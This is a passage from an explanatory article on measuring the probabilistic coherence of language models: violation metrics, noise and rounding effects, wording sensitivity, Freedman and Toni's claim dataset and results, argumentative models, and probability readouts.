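Paleka and colleagues count a pair of answers as a violation if V is at least 0.01, so 0.50 and 0.60 only just fail. Small misses near the middle of the scale give a very low V. For 0.50 and 0.51 it is about 0.0001, a hundredth of its value for 0.50 and 0.60, where the miss is ten times as large. The metric is stricter near the ends of the scale. Answers of 0.95 and 0.01 fail with a V of 0.016, although their sum is only 0.04 short of 1.

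The formula also works for a reversed pair if *p′* replaces 1 − *n*. The trader's best move is to bring both prices to the same value, as it would be if the claims were equivalent. The strike pair, at 0.40 and 0.50, scores 0.010. A pair in the right order scores zero.

Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the total stake to one unit, so the profit on a single pair is half the gap, as in the handedness bet. That profit is 0.05 for prices of 0.50 and 0.60, and also for 0.89 and 0.01. The two kinds of profit are in different units, so a score of 0.01 in one paper isn't comparable to 0.01 in the other.

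| Measure | Answers 0.50 and 0.60 | Answers 0.89 and 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Miss, \|p + n − 1\| | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Profit at fixed prices, per unit staked | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Profit against a logarithmic market maker | 0.010 | 0.057 |
| Miss in log-odds | 0.41 | 2.50 |

The last row uses *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are zero at a probability of 0.5 and grow without limit in magnitude towards 0 and 1. The log-odds of a claim and its complement should add up to zero. Li and colleagues use this scale as a secondary check, because a confident model, which answers near 0 or 1, may have small misses in probability for that reason alone. Answers of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they raise anything below 0.01 to 0.01 and lower anything above 0.99 to 0.99, and the results depend on those limits. They put more trust in a different check, which compares two systems only on pairs where both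 gave the base claim a similar probability.

Fixed prices help with larger sets of claims because finding the best combination of bets is then a *linear program*, which standard software can solve exactly. Andrews and Sarkar show that the resulting profit is also a distance from coherence. It is the smallest amount by which each answer must be allowed to move for the whole set to become coherent. In the earlier stock-return answers, where the two halves of a range added up to less than the whole, raising each half by about 0.011 and lowering the whole by the same amount closes the gap.

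This distance can show that two violations have one cause. The probabilities for the strike claim break both rules, with 0.40 for the base claim, 0.50 for the narrower claim and 0.35 for the complement. Raising the base claim and the complement by 0.125 each makes them sum to one. It also puts the base claim at 0.525, above the narrower claim's 0.50, which removes the reversal. The whole set therefore scores 0.125, the same as it would without the reversal. A tester who scores the two rules separately would count the same low answer twice.

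Adding claims to a set can raise this score but never lower it, so models can be compared fairly only on the same set of claims.

### How often does a coherent model break the rules by chance?

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, note that a model can break a rule through this randomness alone and that averaging several answers helps.

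The earlier figures for how often a coherent model reverses a close pair come from a general formula. Let each answer have an independent normal (bell-curve) error with standard deviation σ, and let δ be the true gap between the two claims. The difference between the two answers combines two errors, so its variance is σ² + σ² and its standard deviation is σ√2. The model reverses the pair when this combined error exceeds δ, which has probability

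Φ(−δ/(σ√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If δ and σ are both 0.05, this is Φ(−0.71), or 24%. Averaging *m* answers to each question divides σ by √m. With five answers, the probability of a reversal falls to Φ(−1.58), or about 6%.

The sum of a claim's probability and its complement's also has an error with standard deviation σ√2, which is 0.071 here. The sum differs from 1 by more than 0.10 with probability 2Φ(−1.41), or about 16%. The average absolute difference is 2σ/√π, or 0.056, even though the model's average answers are perfectly coherent.

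| Answers averaged per question | Pairs reversed, true gap 0.05 | Complements missing by more than 0.10 | Mean of \|p + n − 1\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 16% | 0.056 |
| 2 | 16% | 5% | 0.040 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.2% | 0.025 |

This kind of noise does not bias the signed mean, because positive and negative errors cancel over many pairs. It can also hide violations. If a model's average answers to a pair were in the wrong order by 0.05, its individual answers would still be in the right order 24% of the time.

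A violation's score can depend on whether the tester averages the answers before or after scoring them. Suppose a model gives a claim and its complement 0.70 and 0.40 on one run, and 0.60 and 0.30 on another. The pairs sum to 1.10 and 0.90, so each run misses 1 by 0.10, and so does the average run. But the averaged answers are 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to exactly 1. Freedman and Toni average five answers before scoring, while Andrews and Sarkar score each run separately in their main experiments, which leaves more noise in the result. For a method in which the model scores arguments for and against a claim, Freedman and Toni had the resources for only one run per claim, so those results may be noisier.

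Whether to remove the noise depends on the purpose. Someone studying what a model's answers have in common across runs should average them. But most users ask only once, so the answer they get includes the noise. Fluri and colleagues argue that a model that often contradicts itself through randomness should not be trusted when much is at stake.

The calculation needs a realistic σ. Paleka and colleagues have a second metric that allows for noise, but they assume how large the noise is. They imagine an ideal forecaster who simulates the future 400 times and reports the share of simulations in which the claim comes true. The standard deviation of these answers would be 2.5 percentage points at a probability of 0.5 and half a point at 0.01. The metric divides the miss by √(p(1 − p) + n(1 − n)), with a small constant under the root to avoid division by zero. A pair is a violation if the result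 exceeds 0.129, which would happen to the ideal forecaster about 1% of the time. Answers of 0.50 and 0.60 score 0.14, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01, which also miss by 0.10, score 0.30.

They chose 400 to make the verdicts similar to those of the arbitrage metric, and they say it is not an estimate of any model's noise. Real models can be much less noisy. Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each question five times, and it gave the same answer every time for 95% of the questions. Averaging its answers could therefore do little to reduce its violations.

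### Ties from round numbers

Models tend to give round numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models how confident they were in their answers to quiz and maths questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Between 89% and 97% of the replies were multiples of five. Each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible numbers. Increasing the randomness had little effect, with 88% of GPT-5.2's replies still multiples of five. These figures make frequent ties likely on disputed claims, but they don't directly predict how often a model would tie, because many of the replies were 90, 95 or 100 and its probabilities for disputed claims may be more spread out.

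Suppose a coherent model rounds its probabilities to the nearest 0.05. If its unrounded probabilities for two claims differ by 0.02, it gives both claims the same number unless a rounding boundary falls between them. The chance of that is 0.02/0.05, or 40%, so 60% of such pairs are ties. Strict scoring counts these ties as failures, even though the model is coherent.

Rounding on its own can never reverse the order of two probabilities, because the larger number never rounds to the smaller result. The probabilities of a claim and its negation also still sum to one after rounding, except when they fall exactly halfway between two steps. For example, 0.42 and 0.58 become 0.40 and 0.60. But if a model favours some numbers over their complements, such as often writing 0.85 but seldom 0.15, that preference can make the sums differ from one.

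In larger sets, rounding can create real incoherence, but only up to a limit. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding changed each answer by at most 0.00005 and could add at most the same amount to the profit. If answers were rounded to the nearest 0.05, the limit would be 0.025, which is larger than many of the violations a tester may hope to detect.

Strict scoring counts ties as failures, which makes it hard to compare a pass rate with the 50% that random guessing would achieve. Suppose a model puts 45% of pairs in the right order, reverses 15% and ties on 40%. Its strict pass rate of 45% is worse than guessing, yet it gets the order right three times out of four when it gives two different numbers. If ties pass, its rate is 85%. Either rate alone can mislead, so a tester should report the shares of correct, reversed and tied pairs.

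Averaging several answers, as Freedman and Toni do, breaks some ties, because the mean of five multiples of five can be any whole number of points. But if the two claims have nearly the same average probability, which one gets the higher mean is largely a matter of chance. About half of these broken ties become reversals, and the other half become passes that are also due to chance.

### Why repetition does not remove the effects of wording

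A model's answer can depend on a question's wording as well as its content. The two claims in a pair are worded differently, so part of the gap between their probabilities may come from the wording rather than the logical relation. Repeating each question in the same words doesn't remove this effect.

Suppose wording shifts each answer with a standard deviation of 0.05, and random noise of the same size is added. If the true gap is 0.05, a single run puts 31% of pairs in the wrong order. Averaging five runs lowers this only to 26%, and no number of runs can lower it below 24%.

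A program with no randomness can still give inconsistent evaluations. Fluri and colleagues tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero in a fully deterministic mode, so chance variation between runs could not affect the results. They gave it 200,000 positions without pawns, then rotated or mirrored the boards, which doesn't change who is winning. On a scale from −1 to 1, the evaluation changed by more than 0.05 in 20% of positions, more than 0.10 in 6%, and more than 0.25 in 0.6%.

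Li and colleagues correct for repeat noise with a *noise floor*, the violation that a coherent model with the same noise would show. They ask every question twice. If the first answers are p₁ and n₁ and the repeats are p₂ and n₂, the noise floor is the mean of

|(p₁ − p₂) + (n₁ − n₂)| / √2.

Any lasting incoherence is the same in both runs, so subtracting one run from the other cancels it. The difference contains the noise of both runs, and dividing it by √2 gives the amount in one run. For example, if a model gives a claim 0.70 and its negation 0.36, the violation is 0.06. If it gives 0.68 and 0.35 on the second run, the violation is 0.03. The two differ by 0.03, so the pair contributes 0.03/√2, or 0.021, to the noise floor. The correction is exact for independent normal errors and approximate for answers that move in steps.

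For Jev, the noise floor was 0.013 and the mean violation 0.064, so repeat noise explains little of its incoherence. Averaging Jev's two runs lowered the mean violation only to 0.063. Averaging gives a better idea of the noise's effect than subtracting the noise floor from the mean violation, because random error enlarges some violations and shrinks others.

But this noise floor covers only identical questions. Li and colleagues did not generally reword their claims, but they described each complement in two ways, as "not X" and as "either Y or Z". Jev's answers to these two descriptions differed by 0.060 on average, almost as much as the violation itself. Some of the apparent failure of logic could therefore be sensitivity to wording.

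In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tests the effect of question wording. Potash compares a model's direct estimate of a probability with the estimate implied by its answers about separate cases, such as a news source being careful or careless. The difference between the two, in log-odds, is the *residual*. For a subset of items, Potash measures the residual three times, with questions that begin "What is the probability that", "How likely is it that" and "Estimate the probability that".

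The method treats each residual as a lasting part, specific to the item, plus an error that changes with the wording. To estimate the error's variance σ², Potash takes the variance among the three residuals for each item and averages it over all items. The *persistent residual* is then

√(mean of r̄² − σ²/3),

where r̄ is an item's average residual over the three wordings. Subtracting σ²/3 removes the noise that remains after averaging three values. If the result under the root is negative, the persistent residual is set at zero.

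The same calculation works for complements, with p + n − 1 as the residual. Here are two invented models.

| Model | Claim 1, three wordings | Claim 2, three wordings | Mean size of residual | Persistent residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +0.12, +0.10, +0.08 | −0.12, −0.10, −0.08 | 0.10 | 0.099 |
| Unsteady | +0.15, −0.10, −0.05 | −0.15, +0.10, +0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |

The mean violation size is the same for both models, but only the steady model contradicts itself in the same way however the question is worded. Averaging answers over more runs with varied wordings would therefore reduce the unsteady model's violations but not the steady model's.

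Potash also divides the persistent residual into a lean that all items share and a spread between items. The steady model has no overall lean because the errors on its two claims are in opposite directions and cancel out. A single fixed correction could repair both errors if each were +0.10, but it can't repair errors in opposite directions.

GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same mean residual, 0.26 log-odds, but their persistent residuals were 0.11 and 0.28 respectively. This contrast is only suggestive, because the estimates come from 57 items and their confidence intervals overlap. The three wordings changed only the opening of the question. If a model mishandles the word "not" inside a claim, it will do so after all three openings, and the method will count this as persistent incoherence.

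### Passing without knowing anything

A program that gives 0.5 to everything satisfies complementarity, and it satisfies monotonicity if ties count as passing. Paleka and colleagues mention this case and recommend using many different checks. The program would fail their rule for conditional probabilities, since 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

| How the program answers | Complementarity | Monotonicity, ties pass | Monotonicity, ties fail | Three exclusive labels sum to 1 |
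|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to every claim | passes | passes | fails | fails, sum is 1.5 |
| 0.7 to every claim | fails by 0.4 | passes | fails | fails, sum is 2.1 |
| 1/3 to each label, 2/3 to each pair of labels | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Certain of one outcome | passes | passes | fails on most pairs | passes |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | almost never passes | passes half the time | passes half the time | almost never passes |

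Strict scoring catches the constant answers but not a program that bases its answers only on the form of the claim. Li and colleagues point out that giving 1/3 to every single label and 2/3 to every complement satisfies all their rules while conveying nothing about the item. A similar program could pass the tests for narrower claims, broader claims and complements by always answering 0.4 for "A and C", 0.5 for A, 0.6 for "A or C" and 0.5 for "not A".

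Random answers give a baseline for the scores. If a program gives a claim and its negation two unrelated random numbers between 0 and 1, their sum misses one by 0.33 on average, and by more than 0.10 in 81% of cases. A program that gives 0.7 to every claim misses by more (0.40), even though it never gives a narrower claim a higher probability than a broader one.

A coherence score therefore needs to be paired with a measure of whether the answers contain any information. Accuracy can serve as that measure when outcomes or expert labels are available. Li and colleagues found that Jev gave the highest probability to the reference label 64% of the time. For claims with no settled truth value, a tester can at least check how much the probabilities vary between base claims, since a program that gives every base claim 0.5 would show no variation.

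## What did the first test with specialised and generalised claims find?

Other researchers had checked whether a language model's probabilities fit together before Freedman and Toni did. In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for forecasts and found contradictions, for example in how the models expected sporting records to change from year to year. Their examples included entailment, such as the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win the football World Cup. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, used artificial texts to measure how far a model's degrees of belief break the rules of probability. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* reports that models deviate from these rules in ways that resemble people's deviations.

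By December 2024, Paleka and colleagues were scoring forecasts against ten rules, including rules for negation, entailment, "A and B" and "A or B". Since "A and B" is narrower than A, and "A or B" is broader, these rules already covered every comparison that Freedman and Toni make. *A Peek into Token Bias* (2024) used generated pairs of options in which one was a narrower version of the other. In one template, the first option is that a celebrity does something unlikely, and the second is that the celebrity does the same thing and then something very likely. But the models had to choose which option was more likely, so the test produced no probabilities to compare.

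Freedman and Toni added a fixed collection of uncertain claims, many of them about history and science, each with one narrower claim, one broader claim and a complement. Their test seems to be the first only in that limited sense. All seven models they tested date from August 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

### From 800 drafts to 517 sets of claims

Freedman and Toni had GPT-4o write the base claims, asking for claims with a 10% probability of being true, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. They also varied the prompt, asking the model to pose as an expert, write historical claims or write scientific claims. Each version produced 200 claims, for a total of 800, so the plain prompt must have counted as a fourth version. The requested percentages helped produce a mix of likely and unlikely claims, but were not used in the scoring.

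A simple text comparison then removed any claim that overlapped with another by at least 90%. Freedman and Toni read the rest and removed those that made no valid statement or could not reasonably have a probability. This left 517 claims, less than two-thirds of the drafts. Text comparison misses claims that mean the same thing in different words, but Freedman and Toni accepted some of these because wording can change a model's answer. As a result, the 517 claims are not fully independent, and the usual margins of error are a little too narrow.

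GPT-4o also drafted the companion claims, following examples written by Freedman and Toni, who corrected the faulty drafts. They do not report how many drafts were faulty or whether two people judged the same pair separately, so the share of labels that are still wrong is unknown.

The finished *Rational Probabilistic Belief dataset* has 2,068 claims in 517 sets of four. Freedman and Toni released it on GitHub with their code. They used 117 sets to choose a prompt and kept the other 400 for the test, so that they couldn't pick a prompt because it happened to suit the test claims. OpenAI's o1 wrote three of the four candidate prompts. The fourth, which did best, came from an earlier paper by Freedman, Toni and colleagues.

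That prompt asks the model to act as an analyst and say how confident it is that a statement is "correct, accurate, and truthful". The answer must be between 0% (definitely invalid) and 100% (definitely valid). The prompt also invites the model to be cautious and give moderate probabilities when it is unsure.

### Seven models and four methods

Five of the models had openly available weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. These were Meta's Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Google's Gemma and Gemma 2, and Mistral AI's Mixtral. The other two were OpenAI's GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini. To save money, Freedman and Toni ran GPT-4o on only 100 of the 400 sets. They also compressed the open models by storing each weight in four bits. All the models ran at a *temperature* of 0.7, a setting that favours more likely words but leaves some randomness in the choice.

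With *direct prompting*, the model reads the prompt and writes a number. Freedman and Toni collected five answers to each question and used the mean.

*Chain-of-thought prompting* encourages a model to reason in writing before it answers. Freedman and Toni added "Let's think step by step" to the end of the direct prompt, which tells the model to reply with only a confidence score. If they left that instruction in place, it conflicted with the added sentence, and some models may have skipped the reasoning. The results are therefore weak evidence of what reasoning can do.

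*Top-k logit sampling* uses the model's probabilities for its next token, which is a word or part of a word. Here the next token should be a number. In one of Freedman and Toni's examples, the model assigns a probability of 0.803 to 95, 0.179 to 90, 0.010 to 98, 0.007 to 85 and 0.001 to 80. Multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results gives about 94. This result does not depend on which number the model picks, so the model needs to answer only once. The method worked only for the two OpenAI models, since the open models did not reliably put a number first.

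The remaining method needs more explanation, because it replaces the model's single judgement with a small debate.

### Argumentative language models

An *argumentative language model* is an ordinary language model that writes arguments for and against a claim and rates them. A fixed formula then turns the ratings into a score. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues designed it to decide whether claims are true (*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, 2024). One of their examples is the claim that it is a good idea to drink milk when you have a cough.

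1. The model writes one short argument for the claim, such as that milk is a traditional remedy, and one against it, such as that no scientific study has confirmed the benefit.
2. It then writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two. There are now six arguments below the claim, in two layers.
3. In separate prompts, the model rates from 0% to 100% how good a case each argument makes. It also rates the claim itself, which brings the number of ratings to seven.
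4. The formula works upwards from the bottom layer, adjusting each rating by the strengths of the arguments for and against it.

Suppose a claim or argument has rating *v*, and the arguments for and against it have strengths *s* and *a*. Its final strength is

- v + (1 − v)(s − a) if the supporting argument is at least as strong;
- v − v(a − s) if the attacking argument is stronger.

The formula moves the rating part of the way towards 1 or 0, and the distance depends on how lopsided the debate is. (The general version, called DF-QuAD, first combines several supporters or attackers into one strength. With one of each, that step changes nothing.)

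In an invented example, the model rates the claim about milk at 0.60. It rates the "traditional remedy" argument at 0.70, but that argument has a supporter at 0.50 and an attacker at 0.80, so its strength falls to 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.49. The "no scientific study" argument starts at 0.60, with a supporter at 0.70 and an attacker at 0.50, and rises to 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.68. The argument against the claim is now 0.19 stronger than the argument for it, so the claim's strength falls to 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.19, or about 0.49.

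Freedman and colleagues count a claim as true if this strength is above 0.5. The main advantage is that a user can see why the system reached its verdict and can dispute it. In one of their examples, a user lowered the rating of a fallacious attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5, which changed a wrong "false" into a correct "true". Accuracy was about the same as with simpler methods. On three collections of claims with known answers, GPT-4o mini was right 81%, 75% and 71% of the time with two layers of arguments, compared with 78%, 77% and 74% when it just answered true or false.

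A strength of this kind is not automatically a probability, but the formula does treat a claim and its complement fairly. Suppose the complement starts at 1 − v and the same arguments swap sides with unchanged strengths. If the attacking argument was the stronger one, the complement ends at

(1 − v) + v(a − s) = 1 − [v − v(a − s)],

which is exactly one minus the final strength of the claim. The other case works the same way. The trouble is that the model writes and rates a fresh set of arguments for the complement, and nothing makes the two sets match.

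The formula doesn't prevent reversals either. For example, a base claim rated 0.50 would stay at 0.50 if the arguments for and against it were equally strong. A narrower claim rated 0.40, with a supporting argument rated 0.80 and an attacking argument rated 0.50, would rise to 0.58. The model's initial ratings were in the right order, but a persuasive argument for the added detail reversed that order.

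### The scores

The table gives the results for direct prompting. The specialisation and generalisation columns show pass rates, with ties counted as failures. The last column shows the failure rate for complements.

| Model | Specialisation | Generalisation | Complements missing by more than 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 59.5% | 72.5% | 94.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0% | 74.8% | 76.5% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 54.8% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
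| Gemma 7B | 45.2% | 51.5% | 66.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.8% | 78.8% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7% | 77.1% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o (100 sets) | 66.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| **Mean of the seven models** | 58.4% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| Random numbers from 0 to 1 | 50% | 50% | 81% |

The averages hardly changed with chain-of-thought prompting or argumentative models. Specialisation stayed near 58% and generalisation near 73%, and the share of complements missing by more than 0.10 was 73% and 71%. (A few of the averages that Freedman and Toni print differ slightly from the means of their rows. The differences are too small to affect any conclusion.)

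The complement scores are the strongest evidence against coherence. The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, but Llama 3 and Gemma 2 both missed that total by more than 0.10 more often than random numbers would. With a tolerance of 0.15, Llama 3 failed on 90% of pairs, compared with 72% for random numbers. Variation between repeated answers is not a plausible explanation. Freedman and Toni averaged five answers, so a coherent model with normally distributed errors would miss as often as the average model did only if its single answers had a standard deviation of about 0.45. A model that chose between 0 and 1 by coin toss would have a standard deviation of 0.5.

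The published scores show how large the errors were, but not whether the probabilities a model gave to a claim and its complement added up to more or less than 1. That would be the natural place to start looking for a cause.

Every model had a higher monotonicity score for generalisation than for specialisation, whichever method Freedman and Toni used. The average gap was between 13 and 15 percentage points, depending on the method. Gaps for individual models ranged from less than one point (Gemma with arguments) to 22 points (Gemma 2 with arguments). With 400 pairs of each kind, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about three points.

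All seven models were tested on the same claims, so their agreement does not show whether the cause lies in the claims or in the models. If the narrower claims GPT-4o wrote tended to be closer to the base claim than its broader ones, specialisation would be harder for every model.

### How much do ties matter?

Gemma put 45% of the specialised pairs in the right order under direct prompting. Ties may explain why this is below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, if Gemma gave both claims the same number in 10% of pairs, it ordered about half of the others correctly. Freedman and Toni do not report the number of ties.

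Their other methods offer some indirect evidence about the effect of ties. An argumentative model multiplies several ratings together, which should make exact ties much rarer. With that method, Gemma scored 50.0% on specialisation and 50.7% on generalisation, almost exactly what guessing would achieve. This suggests that Gemma probably had little ability to tell which claim was more probable, rather than a tendency to reverse the order. But the average for all seven models stayed at 58%, so ties can't be the main reason why specialisation scores were low, unless the extra noise from using a single run cancelled the benefit of fewer ties.

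Top-k sampling also breaks ties, and here the scores did improve.

| Method | GPT-4o mini: specialisation | GPT-4o mini: generalisation | GPT-4o mini: complements missing | GPT-4o: specialisation | GPT-4o: generalisation | GPT-4o: complements missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 62.7% | 77.1% | 52.9% | 66.0% | 74.0% | 59.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 61.0% | 76.7% | 52.9% | 66.0% | 79.0% | 56.0% |
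| Argumentative | 69.2% | 83.5% | 57.2% | 62.0% | 82.0% | 61.0% |
| Top-k sampling | 71.2% | 82.5% | 54.9% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 58.0% |

In their discussion, Freedman and Toni say that top-k sampling modestly improved monotonicity for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o mini. Their figures show that it did better than direct prompting for both models, by 9 or 10 points for GPT-4o and by 5 to 9 points for GPT-4o mini. The remark makes more sense as a comparison with the best of the other methods, because GPT-4o mini had already done about as well with arguments.

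Top-k sampling may do better because it breaks ties. This explanation fits the table at least as well as the idea that token probabilities reveal better beliefs than written numbers do. In the example with 95 and 90, five sampled answers would all be 95 about a third of the time, and more often at a temperature of 0.7. Two claims can therefore easily end up with identical means, which the strict rule counts as a failure. Top-k sampling gives one claim 94.05 and the other perhaps 93.8, and the pair passes if the order is right. Tie-breaking cannot help with complements, and top-k sampling made almost no difference there.

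### Did larger models do better?

Freedman and Toni conclude that the larger, closed models performed better, and they connect this to the general finding that performance improves with size. The two OpenAI models had the best complement scores under direct prompting. But the models also differed in other ways, so the experiment can't show that size was the cause. Only the open models ran in compressed form. GPT-4o had written the claims that it and its smaller relative then judged, which might have helped or hurt them. And among the open models, Mixtral did worse than both Llama models on specialisation, despite having several times as many parameters.

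GPT-4o did not clearly beat GPT-4o mini either. It led by about three points on specialisation under direct prompting, but with only 100 pairs, GPT-4o's score has a margin of error of about nine points. It did worse than the smaller model on generalisation and complements. A fairer comparison would use GPT-4o mini's answers to the same 100 sets, but Freedman and Toni do not report those separately.

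The paper also reports that when the larger models put claims in the wrong order, they did so by a larger amount. Its example is generalisation, where both OpenAI models had a greater mean deviation than Gemma under every method. Gemma is an odd baseline for concluding that better models make worse mistakes, though, because a model that gives similar probabilities to everything can only make small reversals. Such a model will also do fairly well on complements if its answers are near 50%. Gemma fits this description, since it was close to chance on monotonicity but had the best complement score of the open models under direct prompting. The spread of its answers would confirm or refute this explanation, but the paper does not give it.

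The effect of arguments on complements fits this reading too. Gemma's failures rose from 66% to 84%, as one would expect if the debates pushed its answers further apart, while Llama 3's fell from 94% to 72%. The averages for the two methods are almost the same only because large changes in opposite directions cancelled out, so the choice of method can still make a difference to a particular model.

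Freedman and Toni conclude that the failures are too large for anyone to assume that further scaling will remove them completely. This was a fair warning in early 2025, but the experiment provides little evidence about scaling because it never compared versions of one model that differed only in size.

### Whose probability is it?

Freedman and Toni say they are testing "objective" probabilities, as defined in course notes by the philosopher Agustín Rayo. A claim's objective probability at a given time is the one a perfectly rational agent would assign if she knew everything about the world up to that time and nothing about what came later.

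This works for forecasts but not for most claims about the past. An agent with perfect information about the past would know exactly what the first inhabitants of America ate, so every claim about their diet would have a probability of 0 or 1 for her, however imprecise the carbon measurements were. Yet Freedman and Toni present uncertainty about that diet as an example of objective uncertainty. Their example describes *evidential* probability, the probability that the available evidence supports. The prompt asks for the model's own confidence that a statement is correct, which differs from both.

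The definition also conflicts with their scoring. If a claim about the past is false, the fully informed agent gives both it and the narrower claim a probability of 0, so she fails under the strict rule. She also fails if both claims are true, because both get a probability of 1. She can pass a specialisation test about the past only when the base claim is true and the added detail is false. An evidential reading avoids this, because the evidence will usually leave some chance that the base claim is true without the detail.

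The probability axioms apply whether a probability belongs to a fully informed agent, belongs to a careful reader of the evidence or expresses a personal degree of confidence. A model that gives a narrower claim 0.7 and the base claim 0.5 has therefore made a mistake on all three readings. The confusion between them matters only for ties, which account for an unknown part of the monotonicity scores.

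### Later uses of the result

Later papers have cited the finding but tested it on other material. Li and colleagues list the original test among direct tests of coherence, but use questions with three fixed labels. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses claims from ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events.

In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) used a new kind of test, in which models choose between two options, such as two drugs, and name the attribute that mattered most. They say their 2025 result suggests that models cannot report their confidence in a claim in a way that satisfies the basic axioms of probability. That is broader than the evidence, which covers one basic prompt and seven models from 2023 and 2024. None of these three papers reruns the test on the 2,068 claims, so they provide no newer scores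 to compare with those of GPT-4o and Gemma.

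## Does the verdict depend on how the probability is obtained?

GPT-4o put 66% of the specialised pairs in the right order when Freedman and Toni used the numbers it wrote, and 76% when they calculated a number from its token probabilities. Only the *readout*, the way of getting a probability out of the model, changed. Much of that gain may come from breaking ties between the written numbers, but other experiments have found larger differences that ties can't explain.

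### Three readouts and what they assume

Suppose a tester wants a model's probability that a strike will end this week.

The simplest readout is a *written number*. The tester asks for the probability and the model writes a figure such as "70%". This works with almost any model, but it assumes that the model can report its confidence and that the number refers to the claim itself rather than something related, such as the strength of the evidence.

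To get a *next-token probability*, the tester asks "Will the strike end this week?" and looks up how probable "yes" and "no" are as the model's next token. If "yes" has 0.56 and "no" has 0.24, other tokens share the remaining 0.20. The tester usually ignores those and divides 0.56 by 0.80, the total for "yes" and "no", to get 0.70. This assumes that the probability of "yes" reflects how likely the model takes the claim to be, though a model may lean towards one of the two words whatever the question. The division also forces "yes" and "no" to add up to one within a single question, so that sum is no evidence of coherence, and the tester still has to ask about the complement separately.

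With *sample agreement*, the tester asks the same question many times and counts the answers, so seven "yes" answers out of ten give 0.70. This assumes that a model's answers vary in proportion to its uncertainty, which Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) call "sampling faithfulness" in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*. The assumption is strong, because someone who thinks a bent coin has a 60% chance of landing heads will say heads every time if asked for the likelier side. Llama 3.3 70B did something similar in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026). Over 300 separate requests for one travel destination, it named only two destinations, whereas a single request for a whole distribution produced 35.

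Sample agreement also depends on the temperature. For one-token answers, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. Matta and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities before rescaling, so 0.60 and 0.40 become 0.69 and 0.31. Near a temperature of zero, all the samples agree and the readout is always close to 1.

Two testers can use the same kind of readout and still get different numbers if their prompts differ. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) took five open models' answers to quiz questions and measured how probable each answer was after different prompts. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Most of the difference came from the prompt's instructions.

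Reasoning before the answer also affects the probabilities. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) used models to predict outcomes such as whether a shopper would redeem a coupon. In 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, the probability of "yes" ranked cases more accurately when the model answered at once than when it first wrote a few sentences of reasoning. Neither of these papers tested coherence, but a tester has no reason to expect such different sets of probabilities to get the same result on a coherence test.

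### One model with opposite errors

Li and colleagues ran a coherence test on two readouts of the same model, using 160 items. In 100 items the model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and in the other 60 it judged whether some passages support a "yes" to a medical research question. For each of an item's three labels, they asked whether it applies, whether it does not apply, and whether one of the other two applies, which gives 480 pairs of a claim and its negation. A tenth question asked which label applies.

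They put these questions to Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning mode off, and to Jev, the decision model that returns probabilities instead of text.

| 480 pairs of a claim and its negation | Jev | Qwen, next-token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean miss, \|p + n − 1\| | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Signed mean, p + n − 1 | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs missing by more than 0.10 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
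| Both answers above 0.5 | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Both answers below 0.5 | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Judged by its next-token probabilities, Qwen rejected both the claim and its negation in 196 pairs. When Qwen wrote its probabilities, it more often accepted both. A tester who had only the next-token probabilities would try to explain why Qwen gives claims and their negations too little probability, while a tester who had only the written ones would try to explain why it gives them too much. Repeat noise does not explain the difference, since the noise floor of the next-token readout was only 0.006.

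The written probabilities rarely missed, but their misses were large, partly because the numbers were so coarse. Of Qwen's 960 written answers, 70% were either 0.95 or 0.05. When a claim and its negation each get one of these values, the two either sum to exactly 1 or miss it by 0.90.

Because exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, coherent probabilities for the three "is it X?" questions must average 1/3, and those for the complements must average 2/3. Departures from these averages show which questions are responsible for the incoherence.

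| Average probability of "yes" | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen, next-token | Qwen, written number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The label is X" | 0.333 | 0.380 | 0.238 | 0.342 |
| "The label is not X" | 0.667 | 0.674 | 0.498 | 0.713 |
| "The label is either Y or Z" | 0.667 | 0.624 | 0.435 | not asked |

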